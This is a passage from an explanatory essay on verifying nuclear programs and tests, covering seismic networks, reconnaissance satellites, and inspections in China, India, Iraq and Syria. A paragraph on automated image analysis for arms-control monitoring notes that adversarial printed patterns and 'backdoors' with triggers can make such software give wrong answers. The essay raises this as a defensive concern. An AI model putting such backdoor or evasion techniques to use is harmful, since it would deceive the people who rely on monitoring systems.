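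That threshold varies by region. Kitov (2026), in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020*, found that the organization's reviewed catalog for a region around northwestern China is complete only above about magnitude 4.0. Many seismic stations are arrays, which combine signals from several sensors to make them stand out better from the noise. In principle, sixteen sensors can detect a signal a quarter as strong as the weakest one a single sensor can detect, although the real gain is smaller.

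Radionuclide stations can prove that an explosion was nuclear, which seismic waves cannot do. Two weeks after North Korea's first test, a station at Yellowknife in northern Canada detected xenon-133, a radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground more easily than particles do. No station detected any after the second test, in 2009, so a well-sealed test may never yield this evidence. Few people doubted that the 2009 explosion was nuclear, however, because North Korea had announced it. The seismic record also does not show how much plutonium or enriched uranium the country had left.

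Member states decide whether an event was a nuclear test. *Seismology and CTBT Verification* describes the network's role as giving them technical help with identification. Any member can examine the same recordings, which makes mistakes easier to catch. In September 2017, China's earthquake agency reported a magnitude 3.4 "suspected explosion" in North Korea. The Jerusalem Post's *Two seismic events in North Korea 'unlikely man-made'* reported that the treaty organization judged it unlikely to be man-made because it resembled a collapse that had followed North Korea's sixth nuclear test by eight and a half minutes. South Korea's weather agency also thought it was natural.

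### The double flash of 1979

The evidence was much harder to check in September 1979, before this network existed. On the 22nd, an aging US Vela satellite, built to watch for nuclear explosions above ground, recorded a double flash of light from the far south of the Atlantic or Indian Ocean. A nuclear explosion in the air flashes twice because its shock wave makes the surrounding air opaque, briefly hiding the fireball until the air clears. Vela satellites had already recorded dozens of double flashes that proved to be nuclear tests.

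A White House panel under Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded in 1980 that this signal probably did not come from a nuclear explosion. The satellite's two light sensors had recorded the second flash differently, in a way that did not fit a distant explosion. The panel thought a small meteoroid might have hit the satellite and thrown off fragments that reflected sunlight. Air Force planes had searched for radioactive debris and found none.

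Scientists at Los Alamos and the Naval Research Laboratory thought it was a test, as did many intelligence analysts. The naval scientists relied partly on underwater sounds that they traced to the ocean near South Africa's Prince Edward Islands. In 2018 Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright revived that argument and added reports of iodine-131, a short-lived fission product, in the thyroids of Australian sheep. Many who believe it was a test suspect Israel, perhaps with South African help, but neither government has acknowledged one.

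The case for a nuclear test seems stronger to me, but outsiders cannot check it properly because much of the underwater evidence remains classified. The present network should do better with such an explosion, because infrasound, hydroacoustic and radionuclide stations could each record it and many governments could examine the results.

### The tremor of 22 June 2020

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a US under secretary of state, accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test on 22 June 2020. His speech appears in the Conference on Disarmament's *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). He said China had hidden its testing by "decoupling", which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the seismic waves. He also said China had been preparing for tests with yields in the hundreds of tons.

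Muffling had worried negotiators since 1959. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that it could weaken an explosion's low-frequency waves by a factor of up to 70, but its high-frequency waves by only about 7 to 10, so muffling is less effective against nearby stations that record high frequencies. The office did not consider muffling credible above 10 kilotons. Below 1 or 2 kilotons, it found no convincing evidence that even a dense network inside the country could reliably identify muffled tests. Sykes and Evernden (1982) had argued more confidently, in *The Verification of a Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban*, that the remaining obstacles to policing a ban on all but very small explosions were political.

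The treaty organization replied to DiNanno the same day. It said its stations had found no event consistent with a nuclear test at the time of the alleged explosion, and that later analysis had not changed that finding (CTBTO, 2026). On 17 February, Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, gave more detail. He cited a magnitude 2.75 signal at a station in Kazakhstan, about 450 miles from China's test site at Lop Nur, and saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion, a singular explosion".

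On the same day, the CTBTO reported that its network had recorded two very small events at 9:18 a.m. Universal Time. They were 12 seconds apart and, according to the published coordinates, about 60 km from each other. Both were far below the level at which the network can identify a nuclear explosion, and the organization said it could not determine their cause with confidence from these data alone.

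Ben Dando of NORSAR, a Norwegian monitoring organization, told Brumfiel (2026), in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*, that the ratio of different seismic waves in the American evidence was consistent with an explosion. But the signal was weak and came from one station, so a natural event remained possible. He thought a nuclear test would have had a yield of perhaps tens of tons, or hundreds of tons or even a kiloton if China had muffled it. For comparison, Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group (2026) gives magnitudes of 4.9 to 6.5 for the ten documented tests at Lop Nur between 1990 and 1996.

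Kitov reprocessed the network's recordings for 21 to 23 June, searching for signals that resembled those of known events nearby. He found 30 possible events in the region, 12 of them on the 22nd. Most occurred during working hours and suggested mining or other industrial activity. The official catalog lists one event on the 22nd, with a magnitude of 3.87, which Kitov ruled out as too strong to be mistaken for the alleged test. His automatic search results still need an analyst's review, but they show how many small tremors monitors would have to distinguish from a hidden test.

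Satellite photographs were also inconclusive. In *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, Rodgers and Bermudez compared images of the site's northern tunnel area from 26 March and 25 June 2020 and saw no significant change. They noted that a test could have taken place elsewhere on the site or left nothing visible from above.

China's ambassador in Vienna, Li Song, called the charge "completely groundless" and accused the United States of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *China's Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna*, 2026). He relied on the treaty organization's first statement, but that statement does not prove his claim, because the network cannot rule out an explosion below its detection threshold. The public American case is weak too. Yeaw declined to say whether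 the government had other intelligence, and PISM's *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026) found that no other government had confirmed the accusation by 17 February.

The treaty allows on-site inspections in such disputes, but only after it enters into force. That requires ratification by nine more of the 44 states it lists, including the United States and China. Even then, the parties might argue over what they were looking for, because the treaty has no agreed definition of a nuclear test, as Rodgers and Bermudez point out.

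On 30 September 2026 the United States' nuclear weapons agency set off chemical explosives underground to improve the country's detection of small explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Trevithick (2026) reported in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* that the explosion took place in a tunnel and imitated a muffled nuclear test.

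## China, 1964: reconnaissance aircraft and satellites

Debris filters and seismic stations could detect a test only after it had happened. To follow a weapons program before a test, the United States took photographs from above. From 1956 it used the U-2, a plane that flew at about 70,000 feet. In August 1960 it added Corona, a series of satellites that dropped their exposed film back to Earth in capsules.

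The U-2's best camera could show objects less than a meter across. Corona satellites could show objects about 12 meters across on their earliest missions and about 3 meters across by 1964, enough to make out a large building or a rail line. A U-2 photographed only the strip of land along its route, and every flight risked a diplomatic crisis. President Eisenhower stopped the flights over the Soviet Union after Soviet forces shot one down on 1 May 1960. Satellites avoided that risk, but each Corona mission lasted only days, clouds hid many targets, and analysts could not see the images until the film came down.

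In August 1957, U-2 pilots photographed the Semipalatinsk test site and a plutonium and enrichment complex near Tomsk in Siberia. The United States also used U-2s to photograph China, with Taiwanese pilots flying them, according to *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson, 2001). Coverage of China was sparse; a U-2 photographed the future enrichment plant at Lanzhou, in north-central China, in September 1959, and the next U-2 pictures to show its progress date from March and June 1963.

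### Why diffusion plants were easy to see

A single pass through a gaseous diffusion plant's porous barrier enriches uranium very little, because molecules containing uranium-235 move only slightly faster than the rest. The two kinds of molecule have weights of 349 and 352, and even a perfect barrier raises the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 only by a factor of √(352 ÷ 349), or about 1.0043. A plant therefore repeats the step many times:

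minimum number of stages = log(final ratio ÷ starting ratio) ÷ log(1.0043)

The ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 is about 0.0072 in natural uranium and 9 in uranium enriched to 90 percent. Enriching natural uranium to 90 percent takes nearly 1,700 perfect stages, while reaching 3 percent takes about 340. Real barriers perform worse, and a plant needs further stages to recover uranium-235 from its waste stream.

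Each stage has a compressor and a cooler, so the plant needs a huge hall, a great deal of electricity and a way to get rid of the heat. The first large American plant, K-25 at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, covered about 18 hectares and had its own power station of more than 200 MW.

Lanzhou was smaller. Zhang (2017), in *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile*, puts its design capacity at 100,000 separative work units a year, a measure of how much enriching a plant can do. Diffusion typically uses about 2,500 kilowatt-hours per unit, which gives a rough figure for the power it needed:

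100,000 × 2,500 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 29 MW

According to the National Academies' figures, centrifuges could do the same work with well under 1 MW. Even a modest diffusion plant needs heavy transmission lines, rows of transformers and usually a river, all of which a camera can record.

### What analysts saw at Lanzhou and Baotou

In the State Department's *Chinese Communist Advanced Weapons Capabilities*, an intelligence estimate from April 1962, American analysts admitted to "numerous important gaps" in their evidence. They had not yet recognized the installation at Lanzhou as a diffusion plant.

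The State Department estimate *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program*, dated 24 July 1963, describes a main building whose exterior had been largely complete since 1959. A hydroelectric plant nearby, apparently meant to supply it, still needed much work. One of two transmission lines from a thermal power station looked finished, and workers had installed two of a probable 38 transformers.

The analysts judged the building big enough to make reactor fuel, but thought that weapons uranium would need at least twice the floor area. Zhang (2011), in *China's HEU and Plutonium Production and Stocks*, reports that they based this judgment on the building having room for about 1,800 stages, when they believed 4,000 were necessary. The analysts saw signs that work might be starting on an extension, and concluded that Lanzhou could not produce weapons uranium before 1966 and would more likely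 do so in 1968 or 1969.

That left plutonium. In photographs of Baotou, in Inner Mongolia, the analysts saw a heavily guarded site with what they took to be an air-cooled reactor of about 30 MW and buildings for separating plutonium and shaping the metal. They thought the site could supply one or two crude bombs a year. Fuel would need a year in the reactor, and cooling, reprocessing and making the device would take another 9 to 12 months. If the reactor had started in early 1962, China could test a bomb in early 1964.

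The analysts acknowledged a weakness in this account. Lanzhou's eventual output would be far too large to match a reactor as small as Baotou's, so they believed China must have planned other reactors. They had not found any, but warned that if one was already running, China could test at any time.

### The August 1964 estimate

Photographs from April 1964 showed a 325-foot tower at Lop Nur, a remote desert area in western China. By 9 August, marks on the ground formed about 60 percent of a circle around the tower, nearly 6 km across, and crews were building bunkers and instrument sites. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), dated 26 August, concluded that this was a nuclear test site and could be ready in about two months.

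But they did not think China would have a bomb to test there. New photographs of Baotou had shown construction continuing in September 1963 and apparently finished by March 1964, so they moved the reactor's likely start to late 1963 or early 1964. They allowed at least 18 months from the reactor's start to a test, which made mid-1965 the earliest date for a test using plutonium from Baotou. Better coverage of the site had moved their forecast in the wrong direction, making it more than a year later.

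The analysts recognized that it was "incongruous" to prepare a test site so far ahead of a bomb. They offered two explanations. Other Chinese programs had advanced unevenly, and the Chinese might be starting early because Lop Nur was remote and they could not risk a last-minute delay. The analysts acknowledged that an undiscovered reactor might exist, perhaps in the parts of Sichuan that nobody had photographed. On balance, they expected the test sometime after the end of 1964.

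Others took the test site more seriously. In September the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, told an American diplomat that China could test at almost any time. CIA analysts replied that most of the evidence pointed to a later date, unless China had a reactor they had missed. Some State Department officials also expected an early test, according to Burr's *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (2014). On 29 September Secretary of State Dean Rusk said publicly that an explosion might come soon. China exploded its first nuclear device on 16 October.

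### Uranium in the debris

The US Air Force collected debris from the explosion, as it had in 1949. A bomb splits only part of its fissile material, and chemists can identify the rest in debris from the cloud. In this case they found highly enriched uranium. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told the cabinet about the result on 20 October and wrote in his diary that it came "to our surprise."

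In early November, State Department analysts still could not explain where the weapons uranium had come from. They did not believe that the Lanzhou plant had been running long enough to produce it, knew of no other Chinese source, and found it hard to imagine that the Soviets had supplied it. Later that month, the Defense Intelligence Agency concluded that it came from Lanzhou. In December, a U-2 carrying an infrared sensor confirmed that the plant was operating.

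Chinese sources later reported that when Soviet experts left in August 1960, the Lanzhou enrichment plant was much further along than China's first plutonium reactor at Jiuquan. Chinese officials suspended work on the reactor and gave Lanzhou priority. Workers had installed all the diffusion equipment by November 1962 and started the first group of machines in April 1963. On 14 January 1964 the plant began producing 90 percent uranium-235. A workshop at Jiuquan made the first bomb core in May.

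| Site | What photographs showed | What analysts concluded | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanzhou, mid-1963 | A large hall, with 2 of a probable 38 transformers in place | No weapons uranium before 1966 | The first machines were running |
| Baotou, 1963–64 | A guarded complex under construction | A reactor would yield plutonium for a test by mid-1965 at the earliest | The plant was making reactor fuel |
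| Lop Nur, August 1964 | A tower, bunkers and instrument sites | The site could be ready in about two months | China was preparing the October test |

Atomic-Energy.ru, a nuclear industry website, describes Baotou as a military fuel plant that does not handle separated plutonium. The Jiuquan reactor started in October 1966, two years after the test.

Some of the error came from the limits of photography. The cameras could not see through Lanzhou's roof, and the analysts had images of only about half the places in China that might suit a reactor. Photographs would also hardly have helped them find the first supply of uranium hexafluoride. China had made 18.5 tons of it by October 1963 in a pilot facility outside Beijing, using two simple stoves, each 2 meters high and less than half a meter wide.

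I think the American analysts' assumptions caused more of the error. The earlier nuclear powers had all tested plutonium first, so the analysts expected China to do the same. They also inferred the number of stages in the Lanzhou diffusion plant from the size of the building, which is a poor guide because stages near the top of a plant handle much less gas and can be smaller. The photographs of Lop Nur indicated nearly the right test date, but the analysts discounted them because of their mistaken views about the other two sites.

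These mistakes could have had serious consequences, because American officials had been discussing whether to attack the Chinese program. Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, warned in April 1964 that even a successful strike might not prevent a test, partly because the United States might not know about every facility. Bombing Baotou that summer, for example, would have hit a fuel factory and left the finished uranium core untouched.

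### India, 1998

By 1998 American satellites could return much sharper pictures within hours, but they gave no warning of India's nuclear tests on 11 and 13 May. India held the tests at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert, where it had tested a device in 1974. American analysts were watching the site. Burr records that the CIA missed signs of the coming tests, so US officials had no chance to warn India of the consequences. Seismic stations recorded the explosions as they happened.

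One reason was that satellites follow predictable orbits. People who know when a satellite will pass can work between passes and put things back in place before the next one. In 1995 American diplomats had confronted India about preparations at Pokhran that appeared in satellite images. This showed Indian officials that the Americans were watching and gave them a reason to conceal later work.

Aircraft and satellites are more likely to catch work that takes a long time. Loading a large Russian missile into its silo takes about 12 hours, so satellites need to pass more often than that to be sure of catching it (Morić and Korda, *Inspections without Inspectors*, 2025). Building Lanzhou's main hall or the tower at Lop Nur took far longer, and both were hard to hide when a satellite passed over. At Pokhran the shafts and support buildings already existed, so there was less new construction to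 notice.

The other reason was that analysts did not expect a test. India's new governing party had promised during the election campaign to make the country a nuclear weapons power, but many American officials assumed that once in office it would hold back, as earlier governments had, because of the likely sanctions. Analysts therefore took ambiguous activity at a familiar site to be routine.

In 1964 analysts saw China preparing its test site but wrongly doubted that it had the material for a bomb, whereas in 1998 they knew that India could build a bomb but missed its preparations for a test.

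### From spy satellites to commercial images

For decades only a few governments had satellite images sharp enough for this work. In 1999 an American company launched Ikonos, the first commercial satellite with a resolution of about 1 meter, so each pixel covers a square of ground about that wide. The sharpest images commonly on sale now have a resolution of 30 cm. American spy satellites take sharper pictures. In 2019 President Trump posted a classified picture of a failed Iranian launch, and outside analysts inferred a resolution of 10 cm or finer.

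Commercial satellites also take pictures more often. The company Planet photographs nearly all of the Earth's land every day at a resolution of 3 to 4 meters, close to Corona's in 1964. A sharper picture of one site usually costs a few hundred to a few thousand dollars, which a university or small research institute can afford.

Radar satellites work at night and through clouds. They send out microwave pulses and record the strength of each echo and its phase, the point the returning wave has reached in its cycle. A small change in the ground alters the phase, so comparing two passes can reveal vehicle tracks that an ordinary photograph would not show. Radar images taken before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine showed military tracks in fields near a base at Yelnya, in western Russia. With a longer series of images, analysts can measure ground movements as small as a millimeter. The IAEA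 uses this technique to look for undisclosed activity at nuclear sites between other observations.

Thermal sensors can show whether a plant is running, as the infrared flight over Lanzhou did, but their images are usually much less sharp than those from visible-light cameras. Free thermal images from the American Landsat satellites have a resolution of about 100 meters, so they are better for monitoring reactors and large industrial plants than small workshops.

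Over two months in 2021, several teams outside government used satellite images to show that China was building hundreds of missile silos in its northern deserts. Silos are easier to find than many other targets because countries build them to similar designs, often in large groups far from cities. Digging a hole the size of an American Minuteman silo also produces about 1,100 cubic meters of earth. Morić and Korda think the US government probably knew about many of the Chinese silos already, but publication let everyone else examine the evidence.

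Images are often most useful alongside written sources. A study group at the Sasakawa Peace Foundation in Japan compared commercial satellite images with Chinese government documents and company websites to work out where China does each step of making warheads.

### Counting missiles without inspectors

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. It had capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed 18 inspections a year, but Russia had suspended its participation in 2023 and opposed further inspections. Morić and Korda propose an interim agreement that would keep the limits and use satellites to check compliance.

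They call their method "cooperative technical means" because each country would help the other's satellites. One side would choose a silo and a time, and the other would open its door as a satellite passed. Bombers and mobile launchers would carry large codes that satellites could read. To let the other side count warheads, a country would remove a missile's nose cover and expose the cones underneath. Roads outside warhead stores could be surfaced with compacted sand, on which radar shows vehicle tracks clearly.

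There is some evidence that satellites can catch large violations even without this help. In January 2025, nearly two years after Russia's suspension, the US government reported high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the treaty's limits. But the government could draw on every kind of American intelligence for that judgment, including the sharpest satellites. Commercial images might not be good enough for some of the proposed checks. A resolution of about 2 meters is enough to see an open silo door, but nobody has shown that a 30 cm image can reliably reveal whether a missile is inside. In one image of a submarine, Morić and Korda could not tell loaded missile tubes from tubes with protective seals.

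Satellites also could not distinguish a real warhead from a decoy, although counting the cones would set an upper limit on the number of warheads. Morić and Korda accept that a country might hide a few weapons, but argue that hiding enough to matter militarily would require more sites and traffic, which satellites would probably notice. That seems reasonable for missile silos and bombers, but is less convincing for small, easily moved warheads, which Morić and Korda say satellites are unlikely to track regularly.

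Morić and Korda want software to count aircraft and flag unusual activity, because there are too many images for people to study. Jingjie He (2026), in *The emerging AI battlespace*, warns that an adversary can attack such software. The article cites earlier experiments with printed patterns that stop a program from recognizing an aircraft, and with "backdoors", which make a program give wrong answers when it meets a particular trigger. A person might spot a strangely painted bomber at once, but only if the software had selected that image for review. Having people check a random sample of images would reduce this risk, but it would take time.

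### What stays under the roof

Aerial and satellite photographs are best at showing construction, the size of a site and changes over time. They are much less reliable for showing activity indoors, and owners can move more of their activity out of sight. In the 1960s Chinese planners wanted their next nuclear plants "near mountains, scattered and concealed." In 1967 China began building a plutonium complex in caves under a mountain at Fuling, but never finished it.

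Estimates of a plant's output can be very uncertain even when the plant is clearly visible. Zhang estimated the power of the Jiuquan reactor from commercial images of its six cooling towers, each about 30 meters across at the top. A tower of that size could remove 14 to 140 MW of heat. If four towers were in use and carried 85 percent of the reactor's heat, its power was between 70 and 660 MW. The amount of plutonium a reactor makes depends largely on its power and how long it runs, so the images left an almost tenfold range in estimates of plutonium production.

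Written records did more than the pictures to improve estimates of China's plutonium stock. In 2011 Zhang estimated that China had 1.8 tons of weapons plutonium, plus or minus 0.5. Six years later, Zhang raised the estimate to 2.9 tons, plus or minus 0.6, after studying newly available Chinese accounts of how the plants had operated. The difference is more than 130 significant quantities.

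## Iraq and Syria: programs that stayed hidden

Inspectors can enter buildings that satellites can only photograph from above, but they may not have the right to enter the building next door. Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, promising not to build nuclear weapons and accepting IAEA inspections. In the 1980s it ran a secret enrichment program, partly at a site that inspectors visited twice a year.

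Estimates of the cost of Iraq's program vary widely. *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (Davis and Kay, 1992) says the whole weapons effort cost perhaps $5 to $10 billion between 1981 and 1991 and employed about 7,000 scientists and 20,000 other workers. *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (Albright, 1997) puts the cost of enrichment alone at more than $1 billion. Davis, Kay and Albright all took part in the inspections after the 1991 Gulf War.

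### A quarter of the site

The Tuwaitha research center, near Baghdad, had two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage building under safeguards. These took up little more than a quarter of the site, according to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992). Inspectors checked that the nuclear material Iraq had declared was still there, and had no routine right to inspect the other buildings.

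The IAEA could call for a special inspection elsewhere, but Davis and Kay report that it had never done so in any country. No government had asked for one in Iraq or supplied evidence to justify one. The IAEA's directors also had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies.

Iraqi scientists developed enrichment equipment in buildings that inspectors did not visit. They also secretly irradiated uranium in a safeguarded reactor and separated about 3 grams of plutonium. That was far too little for a bomb, but the work gave them practice.

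### Enrichment with magnets

Iraq's main method was electromagnetic separation. A machine gives uranium atoms an electric charge, accelerates them into a beam and bends the beam with a magnet. The heavier atoms follow a slightly wider curve. If all the atoms have the same charge and energy, the radius of the curve depends on the square root of their mass:

radius for uranium-238 ÷ radius for uranium-235 = √(238 ÷ 235) ≈ 1.0064

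Iraq's larger machines bent the beam at a radius of about 1 meter, so the radii of the two curves differed by about 6 mm. After half a circle, the two kinds of atoms would land about 13 mm apart, far enough for separate pockets to collect them.

One pass through such a machine enriches uranium far more than one stage of a diffusion plant, but the beam carries very little material. Iraq designed each ion source, the part that produces the beam, for a current of 150 milliamps and hoped to run it 55 percent of the time. That current carries about 9.4 × 10¹⁷ uranium atoms a second, of which 0.72 percent are uranium-235, so each source would collect at most 46 grams of uranium-235 a year. Iraq wanted 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium a year from its first plant, which would take about 300 sources.

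The United States used machines of this kind, called calutrons, to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb. It gave them up once gaseous diffusion worked, and later declassified much of the technology. Most experts expected Iraq to use centrifuges, according to the Wisconsin Project's *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program*. The physicist André Gsponer was an exception. He says in *Iraq's calutrons* (2001) that he concluded in 1979 that Iraq intended to use calutrons, but he did not write a report about it until 1995.

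Calutrons suited Iraq better than the experts realized. The country had cheap hydroelectric power, much of it idle. According to Albright, Iraqi scientists also noted in a 1981 evaluation that the method was well documented in public, had no fast-moving parts, and relied on equipment that was mostly free of export controls. Iraq rejected gaseous diffusion partly because it feared that buying the equipment would attract attention. For its calutrons, it ordered iron magnet cores from a European foundry in a rough shape that would not arouse suspicion, then finished them at home.

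Iraqi engineers also improved on the wartime machines by adding computer controls, which shortened the time between batches. Thorne objects to calling the process "obsolete", because modern computers and magnet technology could transform it for a country that did not mind the expense.

### Tarmiya and the trucks

The first full-scale plant was at Tarmiya, 45 km north of Baghdad. It cost an estimated $2 to $3 billion, and Iraq was building a copy at Ash Sharqat in the north. Tarmiya's main hall measured about 80 by 120 meters and had room for 70 separators. The site's substation could supply 175 MW, about six times the power that China's Lanzhou plant probably needed.

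Analysts had noticed Tarmiya by the time of the Gulf War but thought it might be a centrifuge plant or a missile factory. Some of the usual clues were missing. The power line ran underground, and the site had no air defenses or rows of fences because the army had closed off the whole surrounding area. Early in the war, an American plane diverted from another mission hit the largest building with a few rockets. Reconnaissance then showed hundreds of people carrying equipment out of it, which convinced the Americans that the site was important, and they destroyed it.

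After the war, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare its weapons programs and open them to inspection. The first IAEA team arrived in May 1991 and found buildings stripped of equipment. At Tarmiya, inspectors noticed a huge electrical supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which did not fit Iraq's claim that it had made transformers there. A defector who said he was an electrical engineer then described a large electromagnetic enrichment program. Veterans of the American calutron project studied the inspectors' photographs. Aerial pictures showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha.

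The discs were parts of magnets. On 28 June a second team arrived without notice at a military camp where Iraq was keeping them. Guards refused to let the team in, but inspectors who climbed a water tower saw about 100 trucks leaving through the back. Others drove around the camp and photographed the convoy while Iraqi security men shot at them. On 7 July Iraq declared three enrichment programs and disclosed nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium it had never reported.

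Tarmiya was still far from producing enough uranium for a bomb when the war began, with only eight of its 70 separators running. The Wisconsin Project's *Iraq's Nuclear Weapon Program Profile* gives Iraq's declared output as 640 grams of uranium at 7.2 percent from Tuwaitha and 685 grams at 3 percent from Tarmiya. Together these contain about 67 grams of uranium-235, less than 0.3 percent of a significant quantity. Albright thought Tarmiya would have produced its first 15 kg of weapons-grade uranium from natural uranium in 1993 at the earliest.

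In August 1990, after invading Kuwait, Iraq's leaders also ordered scientists to build a bomb within six months using highly enriched uranium from safeguarded reactor fuel. Inspectors visited only twice a year, so the scientists might have completed much of the work between visits. The project was several months behind when bombing stopped it in January 1991. Inspectors found most of the fuel that May, but they learned about the plan only after Hussein Kamel, the minister who had supervised the weapons program, defected in 1995.

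### Reading uranium from dust

In 1991, inspectors also wiped dust off surfaces and equipment, and laboratories found uranium in it that did not match anything Iraq had declared. Some of the uranium was so depleted in uranium-235 that only electromagnetic separation could have produced it, according to the IAEA's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002). The agency made this kind of environmental sampling a regular part of its inspections starting in 1996.

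An inspector puts on clean gloves, wipes a surface with a cotton cloth about 10 cm square, and seals the cloth in several bags. According to *Swipe check* (Dixit, 2016), the IAEA packs the sampling kits in a filtered clean room because one stray particle could cause a false accusation. Staff remove the names of the country and site before sending samples to outside laboratories. They also slip in test samples with known contents to catch mistakes.

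The laboratory can dissolve the whole sample and measure its average composition, or examine particles one at a time. The average can hide a small amount of enriched uranium. If a cloth holds 999 particles of natural uranium and one equal-sized particle enriched to 90 percent, the average is only 0.81 percent uranium-235, but examining the particles individually would clearly reveal the enriched one.

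To examine single particles, analysts use a mass spectrometer. It fires a beam of ions at the sample to knock charged atoms loose, then separates them by mass in a magnetic field. This is the same principle as a calutron, on a tiny scale. The analysts count the atoms of each isotope:

enrichment ≈ uranium-235 count ÷ (uranium-235 count + uranium-238 count)

Suppose the instrument counts 100,000 uranium-238 atoms from one particle. If the particle were natural uranium, it would also count about 725 uranium-235 atoms, with a random error of √725, or about 27 atoms (4 percent). If the particle were 90 percent enriched, it would count about 900,000 uranium-235 atoms, a difference far too large for random error to explain.

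Analysts date plutonium by measuring how much americium-241 has built up since it was last purified. But they cannot tell from a particle how much material a plant made. The particle may also have arrived on clothing or second-hand equipment, a possibility that made samples taken in Iran harder to interpret.

Environmental sampling works best inside a building. Inspectors can also collect soil, water or plants farther away, but the traces there are much more dilute. A few wipes in the closed buildings at Tuwaitha could have exposed Iraq's program in the 1980s, since scientists were running separators there.

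### The Additional Protocol

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model agreement, the Additional Protocol, to close some of these gaps. A state that accepts it must declare its uranium mines, its factories for centrifuge parts, its research on making nuclear fuel and every building on its nuclear sites. Inspectors can ask to enter any of those buildings, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They can also take environmental samples elsewhere in the country to settle a question.

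These rules would have opened the rest of Tuwaitha to inspectors. Tarmiya would still have been harder to inspect, because it was not on a declared nuclear site and Iraq had a cover story for it. Inspectors would have needed a reason to go there, most likely a tip from a foreign government. Baker notes that the protocol lowers the political barrier to investigating suspicious sites, and that such investigations happen much more often under it than under the older agreements alone.

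States can also decline to adopt the Additional Protocol. Syria had a basic safeguards agreement from 1992, but under Bashar al-Assad it never brought an Additional Protocol into force.

### A reactor behind false walls

Around 2001 Syria began building a reactor at Al Kibar, in a desert canyon near the Euphrates. In *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008), American officials explained how they had identified it.

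| Date | What American intelligence had learned |
|---|---|
| 2001 | North Korean nuclear specialists had been working with senior Syrians, probably since 1997 |
| 2003 | The work was probably nuclear, at unknown places in Syria |
| 2005 | The two countries had a project somewhere in the Deir ez-Zor region |
| 2005–06 | Satellite images of the region showed a large building of unknown purpose |
| Spring 2007 | Photographs from inside the building showed a reactor |

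The reactor therefore went unrecognized for about six years. By the time analysts found the building, its exterior was complete. The Syrians had put thin walls and a light roof around the reactor hall, hiding an outline that resembled North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon. An earth wall blocked the view from the canyon floor.

The reactor also had no cooling tower. One pipe would carry river water to an underground tank, and another would return the heated water. Kurchatov had recommended a lakeside site in 1945 for a similar reason. The reactor never ran, so it produced no waste heat or krypton-85 to detect.

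The decisive evidence was several dozen photographs taken with handheld cameras. Some showed the steel lining of the reactor vessel and the pattern of tubes for fuel and control rods, which resembled the pattern at Yongbyon. Analysts confirmed that the photographs showed the same building as the satellite images by matching the windows, doors and ducts. The officials would not say who had taken the photographs.

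They had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but low confidence that it was part of a weapons program. The building had no power lines and was poorly suited to research, so they saw no sensible use for it except making plutonium for bombs. But they had found no plant to reprocess the fuel, and they did not answer when reporters asked where the fuel would come from.

Israel bombed the reactor on 6 September 2007, before Syria had loaded any fuel. Syria denied that it was a reactor, demolished what was left and buried the site. The demolition briefly exposed heavy concrete structures, which matched the earlier photographs.

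IAEA inspectors made one visit, in June 2008, and their samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli munitions, but the IAEA found that unlikely, partly because they had the wrong composition. The particles alone could not prove that the building was a reactor. In 2011 the IAEA's board found Syria in breach of its safeguards agreement, and Syria continued to obstruct the investigation for years.

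In 2024 Assad's government let inspectors take samples at three other sites linked to the reactor. Samples from one site contained many particles of processed natural uranium, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025).

Assad fell that December. On 17 July 2026 the new government told the IAEA that it had found undeclared nuclear material, according to Davenport's *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA* (2026). Al-Monitor (2026) reported about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, 55 of them in fuel rods. The fuel had not been publicly accounted for in the nearly 19 years since the bombing. The IAEA concluded that Syria had made it domestically. ABC News' *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) names a fuel factory and a storage site among the facilities that Assad's government had failed to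 report, but no reprocessing plant.

Excavation also uncovered a cooling system consistent with a reactor. IAEA director Rafael Grossi said the design was "very efficient" at producing material for weapons (Liechtenstein, 2026, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*). His assessment strengthens the 2008 American judgment about the reactor's purpose, although the design alone does not show how far Syria had gone toward a bomb.

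### Counting the programs that nobody found

*Misunderestimation* (2006), a conference paper on failures in American estimates of nuclear programs, found that the United States had overestimated the progress of some programs and underestimated that of others. The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount later wrote a study with nearly the same title.

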